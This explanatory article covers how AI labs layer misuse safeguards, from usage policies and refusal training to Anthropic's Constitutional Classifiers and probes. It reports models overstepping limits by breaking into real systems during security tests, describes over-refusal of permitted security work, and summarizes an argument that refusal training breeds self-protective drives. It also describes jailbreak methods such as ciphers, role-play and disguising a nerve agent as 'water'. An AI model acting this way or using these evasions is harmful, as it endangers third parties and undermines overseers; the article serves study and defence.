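# Layered safeguards against AI misuse, and how labs fund research into misuse

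## What is AI misuse, and why do labs use several safeguards at once?

AI misuse is the use of an AI system by someone who intends harm or knowingly breaks the provider's rules. Labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They try to prevent misuse with safeguards, which are measures that make it harder, less useful or more likely to be detected. Labs seldom rely on a single safeguard. A typical lab publishes rules, trains its model to decline harmful requests, runs separate software that checks the traffic, reviews conversations afterwards and closes offenders' accounts. Engineers call this layered safeguards, or defence in depth. Each layer has a chance to stop misuse that another has missed.

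### Misuse, misalignment and accidents

AI misuse differs from other kinds of AI harm because it involves a person with a bad purpose. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) group the risks of advanced AI into four areas by cause. In misuse, the user is the adversary, as when a hacker has a model help attack critical infrastructure against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against the developer's intent, for example by confidently giving its overseers an answer that it has learned is wrong but that passes their checks. Mistakes involve no adversary, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one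 at fault. Real cases can involve more than one area, and Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of itself.

The distinction matters for design because an obedient model can still be misused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, points out that misuse can occur while the system does exactly what its user asked. Safeguards therefore have to address the purpose of a request as well as its content, but software cannot observe anyone's purpose directly.

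### Who misuses AI, and for what

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides malicious use into four kinds. The report is a review of the evidence, advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Criminals generate content for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. Influence operations use AI text and images to shift opinion. Attackers use models to find software flaws and write malicious code, and people seeking biological or chemical weapons might use them to get laboratory instructions. Fraud is well documented, though nobody has systematic figures on how common it is, and both criminal and state-associated groups already use AI in cyberattacks. It remains hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still hinders people seeking biological weapons.

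Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, as listed by the news site CyberScoop: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and scams, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Distillation breaks the provider's rules more than it attacks anyone, so a definition of misuse has to mention rules as well as harm. The cases ranged from Chinese undergraduates producing software exploits to a Russian-aligned espionage campaign.

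A model helps some of these people more than others. Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available to them, such as a search engine, a textbook or a skilled accomplice. A novice gains a great deal from a model that coaches them through a laboratory procedure they could never have followed from a textbook, while a trained virologist asking the same questions may gain almost nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a person's effective capability as depending on their unaided capability, the AI's capability and circumstances such as the available tools and the restrictions on use. Safeguards tighten those restrictions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests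 had not shown that the models would give such help.

### One request, from account to sanction

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that searches a company's network for machines with a known security flaw. A consultant hired to test the company's defences needs such a program, and so does a thief. Knowledge or work that serves both legitimate and harmful ends, like this program, is called "dual use".

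A user needs an account before typing a prompt. The provider may then have an email address, a payment card and an approximate location, and it can turn away people in sanctioned countries or block sign-ups that look fraudulent. It doesn't yet know what the user wants. The checks are also easy to evade, because a virtual private network disguises the location and a stolen identity can pass a verification step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry association of leading AI developers, lists both weaknesses.

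The usage policy, the provider's published rules, comes next. It defines what every later step looks for but doesn't detect misuse itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one company's process. A safeguards team writes the policy, outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety test it with difficult prompts, and the results inform training and detection. A policy might allow the network scan only with the owner's consent. That rule is clear, but the conversation alone can't establish whether the owner has consented.

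Then the request reaches the model, which may decline it. Developers train the model to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples of requests it should turn down, and by rewarding the answers preferred by human raters or by other AI systems working from written principles. The model works from the text of the conversation, so it cannot check what users claim about themselves, and it usually cannot see what they asked elsewhere. The training also leaves the underlying ability in place, so a user who rephrases the request or puts it in a different context can sometimes still get an answer. A method of doing this is called a jailbreak.

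A classifier is a separate system that scores the request, the reply or the whole exchange as harmful or harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes several designs, including a general language model instructed to act as a judge and a "probe", a small program that detects warning patterns in the main model's internal calculations. Some classifiers can cut off a reply while the model is still writing it. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for one type of harm, and in milder cases it adds instructions that steer the model's answer instead of blocking it.

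The classifier has the text of the exchange, but it can't distinguish the consultant from the thief any better than the model can. The thief gets the program if the lab sets the classifier loosely, and a strict setting blocks the consultant too. The consultant's blocked exchange is a false positive, which is a harmless exchange that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks.

Offline monitoring starts after the conversation has ended. Software summarises each exchange and then examines all the summaries for an account, which can reveal misuse that looks innocent one message at a time. For example, scans of forty unrelated companies in one night look different from a scan of one. Anthropic uses this technique to look for possible cyber misuse, and its investigators also compare account activity with outside information, such as posts on hacker forums. But by the time monitoring starts, the user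 already has the answer. Monitoring also depends on records, which a provider lacks if it has agreed not to keep a customer's prompts and replies (zero data retention), and it doesn't cover anything the user does outside the service.

The last step is to sanction the user. The provider can issue a warning, end the session, close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. Someone whose account is closed may still open another or move to a different company's model.

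The full sequence of safeguards works only if the provider runs the model on its own machines. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once people run the model on their own computers, the developer cannot close their accounts, require a classifier, review logs or recall the copies. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove that behavior with further training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough.

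Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with an open-weight model after people download it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this can protect against harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. They estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

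### Why one safeguard is not enough

No single filter would be enough, if only because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about the key weaknesses of national strategies against biological threats. A health official and an attacker could ask this in the same words. A developer could try to remove such knowledge from the model, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all dual-use biology and computer security knowledge would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and defence. Some of the removed knowledge might still re-emerge, because models can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful whole.

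Users can also spread harmful work over many requests. In a deliberately mild example from Bengio and colleagues, a person asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an older car, and in another which wires have to touch to start it. Someone repairing their own car could ask either question, but the two answers together explain how to steal one. A single exchange gives a model little reason to refuse and a classifier little evidence of misuse, while a review of the whole account might connect the two questions. If the person uses two accounts, an investigator must first discover that the same person is behind both.

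Attackers also adapt, and developers need an example of a jailbreak before they can train a model against it, so they lag behind anyone who invents a new one. One crowdsourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that models had become more resistant during the year, but skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

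Several imperfect safeguards can work better than one because an attacker has to beat them all, but the gain depends on the safeguards failing for different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum asks for safeguards with "uncorrelated failure modes". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how one setting, meant only for internal use, disabled two seemingly separate safeguards. It turned off both the blocking of harmful biological content and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had a model search the affected messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the harm seems to have been slight.

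One safeguard can also make another less effective. A malicious user who is refused learns that they have hit a barrier, and the Frontier Model Forum observes that this may lead them to vary their methods and make the misuse harder to detect. A lab might therefore sometimes prefer to monitor the user rather than refuse, but it has to be confident that it can intervene before the user obtains anything dangerous.

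The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. If he is right, the case for layered safeguards is mainly that they can stop less sophisticated users. That case may still be strong where the threat is biological weapons, because the novices whom AI would help most are also likely to be the worst at defeating several safeguards in a row. It looks weaker for cyberattacks. Anthropic studied accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that orchestration, roughly how well actors organise the work, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors, and that technical skill no longer does.

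### Which safeguards are common, and where companies differ

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards into five types: limiting what a model can do, shaping how it behaves, detecting and interrupting misuse, controlling access, and helping outsiders, such as governments or DNA suppliers, defend themselves. In its July 2025 biology brief, the Forum also sorted techniques into those mentioned in the published safety frameworks of all its member firms, those mentioned by only some, and those still experimental. The table gives the results for the four types of safeguard that developers control directly.

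| Type of safeguard | In all members' frameworks | In some | Experimental or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting capability | None | Filtering training data; "unlearning" of dangerous knowledge | Unlearning (also in this group); narrow specialist models; training on false information |
| Shaping behaviour | Refusal training | Training on feedback from AI systems | Training against known attacks |
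| Detection and intervention | Automatic monitoring of requests and replies | Purpose-built classifiers; monitoring for abuse over time | Access that depends on context; covertly slowing or degrading answers |
| Access control | None | Staged release; blocking sanctioned countries | Identity checks; limits on links to biological design tools |

Refusal training and automatic monitoring are thus the most common safeguards. The table records what companies had written down, which can differ from what they do. For example, half a year later, Bengio and colleagues described training against known attacks as almost universal among leading models.

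GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, published a newer classification in August 2026. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* deals with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks by non-state actors, and covers five practices at three levels. Data filtering and post-training techniques act on the model, monitoring and access control act on its deployment, and evaluation before release belongs to governance. The classification largely overlaps with the industry's scheme from the Frontier Model Forum. The main difference is that GovAI counts evaluation as a safeguard in its own right, because companies use the results in deciding whether and under what conditions to release a model. The Forum treats testing as a way to decide when safeguards are necessary and whether they work.

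Companies differ more in what triggers a safeguard than in which safeguards they name. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation research group METR, counts twelve developers with published policies for severe risks. Bengio and colleagues compared twelve such frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025. OpenAI committed to halting development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards met a set standard, and Meta ruled out releasing a model at its "high" risk level. Microsoft required further review and mitigation at the equivalent stage. xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks.

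Most of the frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously. Unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent receive less attention, so a reader who wants to know how a company handles everyday misuse has to look at its usage policy and enforcement. Few outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks, and there is no standard audit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies from outside, but it covers safety as a whole, and misuse is only one part of that. Anthropic ranked first and the French company Mistral last, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

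## What do usage policies forbid, and what happens to users who break them?

The core bans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much the same: the sexual abuse of children, intimate images made without consent, terrorism, fraud, malicious hacking, and attempts to bypass the company's own safeguards. The policies differ greatly in length. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has fifteen headings with several specific bans under each. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, consist mostly of short phrases. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) fits on about a page. According to Google's *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, its last revision simplified the wording and added some exceptions but no new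 rules.

### Bans, conditions and exceptions

The policies differ on sexual content, political campaigning and weapons. Anthropic forbids sexually explicit content altogether and Google forbids pornography, while OpenAI has no general ban on sexual content involving adults. OpenAI forbids political campaigning, whereas Anthropic's election rules target deception and voter suppression, so an honest campaign leaflet would seem to break OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's weapons rules are detailed and cover targeting software and the arming of drones. Google has no separate clause on weapons and would have to rely on its bans on violence, terrorism and illegal goods.

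Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models. OpenAI's stated safety reason is that a model trained this way can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. The rule also protects OpenAI's business.

Below the outright bans come uses that each company allows on conditions, and exceptions for particular customers or purposes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
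|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed under conditions | Advice or decisions about an individual in fields such as law, medicine, credit and hiring, if a qualified person reviews them and the individual knows AI was involved | Tailored advice that requires a licence, if a licensed professional takes part; high-stakes actions in fields such as housing, credit and migration, with human review | Automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights, with human supervision |
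| Exceptions | Verification programmes for security and life-science work; tailored contracts for some government customers | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners; national security, intelligence and police work after review | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or a public benefit that substantially outweighs the harm |

The conditions mostly guard against carelessness. Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, so an insurer may let Claude approve a claim without review but not reject one. The exceptions matter more for misuse, because outsiders can't learn from the published policy what every customer may do. For example, Anthropic bans the use of Claude to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, but it can adjust its restrictions in a government contract if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

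OpenAI once required developers to submit their applications for review, according to its changelog. In November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register and relied on monitoring instead. The latest version of its usage policies again requires prior approval for national security and police work, and for platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

A developer that lets people download its model can do much less to control how they use it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what the model is used for. A developer could forbid certain uses in its licence and sue someone who broke the terms, but it would first have to find out what that person was doing on their own computer.

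### Where the line falls in security testing

The three companies distinguish the security consultant from the thief in different ways. Anthropic does so by authorisation. It forbids users to find or exploit flaws in a system without the owner's permission, to create malicious software, or to build tools for knocking websites offline. It exempts research, testing and tool development on systems that users own or whose owner has agreed, and within bug bounties, in which organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

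OpenAI forbids users from damaging or breaking into someone else's systems, a ban that includes "malicious or abusive cyber activity". The wording could allow authorised testing but doesn't mention it. Google forbids content that facilitates spam, phishing or malware, whoever asks for it.

Suppose a consultant wants a small piece of malware to test whether a client's antivirus software detects it. Anthropic's exemption covers the request if the client has agreed and the work is legal. OpenAI's rules probably allow it, since nobody is acting maliciously or breaking into anything. Google's rules, read literally, forbid it unless Google decides one of its general exceptions applies. Its policy gives no procedure for claiming an exception.

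However, automatic safeguards also block some work that the policy allows. Anthropic (2026) explains in its Transparency Hub that its security safeguards restrict legitimate dual-use work, such as searching for vulnerabilities, as well as clearly forbidden work, such as writing ransomware. Professionals can apply for looser settings through a Cyber Verification Program, and Anthropic tells users that a blocked request is not in itself evidence of a violation.

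Much of that harm falls on defenders. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to attacks, while their adversaries work without such constraints. Cisco has an interest here because it sells security products, but the complaint follows directly from blocking work that the rules permit.

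### How a written rule changes what a model does

A company has to train its model to follow each rule in the usage policy, because the model doesn't look up the policy before it answers. The company usually begins by finding out where the model's behaviour departs from the rule. Anthropic commissions outside specialists to do this. Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse, described the signals that often appear when an adult is grooming a child. Anthropic used that feedback to revise its policy, retrain its models, update its classifiers and design new tests.

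The retraining relies on the same examples and rewards that teach a model to refuse. The rewards can come from a reward model, a system that rates candidate answers, and developers can change which answers it rates highly when reviewers find that a model is giving harmful ones. Developers also need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because a model trained only on refusals of questions about malware may learn to refuse every question on the subject, including how to remove it.

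Training can also teach a model responses other than refusal. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on conversations about self-harm, where it wanted Claude to respond with care instead of declining to engage. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* addresses a similar problem in conversations about violence. People may bring up a mass shooting because they have seen the news, are writing fiction or feel afraid, so OpenAI trains ChatGPT to distinguish these conversations from ones that move towards threats or real-world planning.

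Labs sometimes address misuse and other risks with measures outside the model. During the 2024 American election, Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, looked for cases in which Claude might give outdated information about voting. In response, Anthropic added a banner that directed users to an authoritative source. Anthropic also tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer before launching it. The tests suggested that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so the company built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts.

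The written rules also specify what classifiers should detect. Anthropic trains some of its classifiers on artificial examples it generates from a list of plain-language rules. Using shared rules makes them easier to apply consistently, but it also means that trained refusals, classifiers and human reviewers can share the same mistake, which is one reason layered safeguards may fail together. If the policy omits a form of abuse, none of these safeguards has been designed to catch it.

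### From a warning to a police report

Anthropic can penalize users by automatically altering a request, issuing a warning or a strike, limiting how fast or how much they can use their account, or suspending or closing it. Google combines automatic detection with human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement. When it confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email. After repeated violations, it may restrict the user's access to its AI products or to their Google account, which for many people also holds their email and photographs. OpenAI warns that users may lose access or face other penalties.

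None of the three policies specifies how many violations lead to each penalty. This lets the companies close an account immediately in a serious case and keeps offenders from calculating how much they can get away with. It also makes it hard for users and other outsiders to tell whether a penalty was consistent with earlier ones.

The companies have made only narrow commitments to report users to the authorities. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material, and other sexual abuse of children, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Anthropic's policy is to report the material it detects there too, along with cases in which a child may be at imminent risk. Neither company's usage policy commits it to reporting planned violence or hacking to the police, though neither rules it out. If the police request account records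 in a child abuse case, Anthropic asks for a subpoena, warrant or other valid legal process before handing them over.

Users can appeal. Google includes an appeal link in its restriction notices, and OpenAI offers an appeal to anyone who thinks it has made a mistake. Anthropic has a separate process for users whose accounts it has disabled because they seem to be under 18. They can get their accounts back by proving their age through Yoti, an outside verification company.

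Enforcement is more complicated when people reach a model through another company's product, because the provider may see only that company's account. Anthropic advises business customers to assign each user an ID and to warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders. They can choose to pass the IDs on to Anthropic, scrambled to protect privacy. If they don't, Anthropic may be unable to single out the offender, and a suspension would then cut off the whole business, including its innocent users.

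### What a count of bans measures

A company can publish how many accounts it has banned, how many users appealed and how many appeals succeeded. These figures give some idea of the scale of enforcement, but they are a poor measure of harm prevented. A spammer who creates a thousand accounts by script can add a thousand bans to the total before sending a message, whereas banning a skilled hacking group with one account adds only one. Some closures may involve no misuse, as when a company disables the account of a suspected minor.

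Changes in the number of bans over time are also hard to interpret. A company may ban twice as many accounts because misuse has doubled, or because it has better detection, stricter rules or more customers. A ban may also come too late to prevent harm.

Appeals have a similar weakness as a measure of mistakes. Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts, receives 2,000 appeals and reverses 200 bans. It has reversed 10% of the contested bans and 0.2% of all bans, but neither figure is its error rate. Many people who lose a free account by mistake will go elsewhere instead of appealing, while some offenders will appeal because they lose nothing by trying. The company could get a better estimate by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans without knowing the original decision. That would measure whether the company had applied its rules correctly, but to estimate the harm prevented, someone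 would have to find out what the banned users did next.

### How banned users return

The simplest way to get around a ban is to open another account. Anthropic forbids banned users from doing this or borrowing someone else's account, and it forbids anyone else from lending them one. The rule gives the company grounds to close the second account, but investigators must first link it to the banned one through something like a payment card, a device or a distinctive pattern of use, and a careful offender changes all of these.

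If an attacker uses a stolen account or access key, the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name, and any ban falls on that customer. Stolen payment cards, which Anthropic's policy also mentions, let an attacker open paid accounts that trace back to someone else.

Resold access may be the hardest to deal with, because a reseller can put many unrelated people behind one account. The provider sees a mixture of harmless and harmful requests and cannot tell who sent which. Closing the account cuts off everyone using it until the reseller opens another. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, and OpenAI's new approval requirement for intermediaries addresses the same problem. Such rules can restrain honest resellers, but providers still have to find the dishonest ones.

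Bans still make misuse harder, because replacing an account takes time and money, and each new account gives the provider another chance to notice the offender. Bans probably deter a casual user far more than a criminal group that buys accounts in bulk.

### Do trained refusals make models behave worse?

People usually object to trained refusals because they inconvenience legitimate users. Simeon Campos, who works on AI safety, thinks refusals can also damage the model. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, written as simeon_c (2026), he describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment.

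Determined attackers try one manipulation after another to get forbidden help, and Campos says no human could resist them as consistently as modern models do. Training a model to that standard embeds the refusal deeply, and he expects the effects to spread to anything near the forbidden subject. The model becomes "paranoid", in his word, and treats a legitimate user as a threat. It may also develop what he calls Omohundro drives, after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which are tendencies to protect itself or gain power because doing so helps with almost any goal.

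Campos then argues that the safeguards' drawbacks outweigh their benefits, at least in computer security, because sophisticated attackers have got round them and used Claude anyway. He would remove most security safeguards, including filters that shut down an AI agent mid-task, and help companies adopt AI for defence. For biology, he would keep the classifiers but remove the trained refusals. He concedes that low-skilled attackers would gain, and he thinks the best policy is probably somewhere between the extremes. He also suspects, though only weakly, that external filters cause the same paranoia by threatening an agent's existence.

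The incident in Campos's title involved his co-founder, known as Davidad, who met with what Campos calls "a functional equivalent" of the computer HAL's refusal in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Campos wrote about the events in a separate post, but *Further Meditations* doesn't name the model, reproduce the exchange or say which safeguards were active. It therefore shows that Campos blames the safeguards for how a model treated his colleague, but not that they caused it. Showing that would require at least giving the same task to a similar model without the refusal training.

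Several recent computer security incidents are well documented. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

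These cases fit his theory poorly. In all of them the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public releases, so the bad behaviour does not require those safeguards. The models also attacked systems they had no permission to touch, which is hard to describe as an excessive fear of hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A simpler reason incidents cluster around security is that security tests give models hacking tools and ask them to break into things.

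Campos could reply that if Anthropic removed only the external filters for these tests, the models still had their refusal training, which could have distorted their behaviour. The incidents count against the broad version of his claim but don't settle the narrower one about trained refusals.

One reason to keep trained refusals is that other safeguards can fail. A configuration error like the one that turned off Anthropic's biology filters and its logging for contractors cannot turn off refusals, because they are trained into the model. Refusals also apply to harms that no classifier covers, and they stay with an open-weight model until someone trains them out. Unlike a filter that cuts off the reply, a model that has learned where the boundary lies can answer the safe part of a question and explain why it is withholding the rest. Refusals do most to stop unskilled users, the group that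 Campos himself expects to benefit from their removal.

His evidence that the safeguards fail is also lopsided, because attacks by people who got past them become news while attacks that a refusal prevented leave little trace. The same problem affects a test he proposes for the labs. He would have OpenAI and Anthropic each estimate the share of recent critical security incidents that involved its models, then double that figure to approximate the share for all closed models. If the result exceeded 50%, he would remove the safeguards built into the models. Doubling works only if the two companies account for similar shares and other closed models add little. More importantly, a high share could equally be a reason for better safeguards, since it would show that attackers depend on models that developers can still restrict access to.

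Another of Campos's proposals would be more informative, and outsiders could carry it out. Researchers would write a series of tasks that move gradually from subjects unrelated to hacking to subjects close to it, and measure how often a model acts against its user at each step. Campos predicts a steep rise near the forbidden subject. A rise alone would not identify the cause, because security tasks may lead any model to act drastically. To identify it, researchers would also have to run the series on versions of one model with more and less refusal training, and only the developer can supply those versions of a closed model.

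## How do classifiers block harmful exchanges as they happen?

A lab can retrain or tighten a classifier without changing the model that answers, because the two are separate. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic has replaced the first version, from early 2025, but still builds classifiers in much the same way.

### From a written list to a threshold

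*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, and the forbidden content includes how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. Listing allowed content keeps the classifier from refusing too many harmless questions about chemistry. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate new training examples from it.

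Language models write most of the examples used to train a classifier. A model without refusal training produces requests in each category, followed by harmful and harmless replies. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless requests collected from contractors. Engineers fine-tune a language model on all of this text until it can estimate the probability that a text is harmful.

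The system blocks an exchange when the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Sharma and colleagues first decided how many wrongful refusals they would tolerate, then looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit was that the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations.

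The first version used one classifier for requests and another for replies. At every token (a word or part of a word), the reply classifier produced a new score estimating, from the text so far, whether the complete reply would be harmful. Chatbots display their replies as they write them, so a system that waited for the end would already have shown the user everything.

The software around the classifier has to work too. In an early test, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply, which made it seem that one participant had beaten the system completely.

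### What the first version stopped, and what it cost

Anthropic began with a strict prototype. It invited outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that some 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of them got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

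The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that happened to contain many of the terms on the grader's checklist. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have helped an attacker much less than their scores suggest.

For the next version, Anthropic expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and used smaller models as classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of this version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

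Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of the nerve agent soman with "water".

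The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have updated them after the first success. But real attackers can take longer than a week and have no reason to report what they find.

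### Judging the reply together with the request

Replacing "soman" with "water" gets past a classifier that reads only the reply, because the reply doesn't show what "water" stands for. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this output obfuscation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In one case, testers had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The paper also describes reconstruction attacks, which hide a harmful question by splitting it into pieces. An attacker might scatter the words across several functions in a computer program, then ask the model to reassemble the question and answer it.

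Such tricks tend to make the model less competent, so attackers lose some of the help they wanted. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science, but only 32% when the researchers used one of these attacks and 49% with another. The gap between the two results is worrying, however, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply alongside the request and updates its score as the reply grows. If the request says to call a reagent a flavouring, the classifier has that instruction as context when it scores the recipe. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against this system, about half the rate for the older design (13 in 695,000). A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.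 However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a larger model had to read every reply.

### A cheap screen before a costly check

Labs can reduce the compute that classifiers use with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. For example, if the first classifier uses 1% as much compute as the main model and the better one uses 40%, escalating 5% of the traffic adds 5% of 40%, or 2%. The cascade therefore uses 3% in all, compared with 40% for running the better classifier on everything.

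A false alarm from the screen only uses some extra computing, since the system doesn't refuse the user unless the better classifier also flags the exchange. Engineers can therefore set a low threshold for escalation, and they have good reason to, because a harmful exchange that the screen misses never reaches the better classifier. If the screen escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the better classifier flags 97% of those, the cascade catches about 95%.

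Anthropic's first cascade used a screen about a third of the size of the exchange classifier and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. It used less than a fifth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone. Much of that saving came from an updated version of the exchange classifier that already needed only a third of the compute, so the cascade itself reduced compute by a factor of less than two. The screen processed all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

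### Reading the model's internal activity

Another type of screen needs much less computation because it reuses calculations that the main model has already done. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about eight billion.

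The probe takes little compute to run but is hard to train, because each training label covers a whole conversation while the probe must score every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and one then turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, since half the conversations containing it are labelled harmful. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. The probe can then give the opening a low score and raise it when the subject changes. During training, the method also averages scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't make a conversation look dangerous.

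Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with a classifier stopped more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers. This is direct evidence that layered safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons.

In the final system, a probe scores every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then adds the two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the total is too high.

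### How strong is the evidence for the new system?

Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system with its predecessors, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
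| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (final system) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computing efficiency. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

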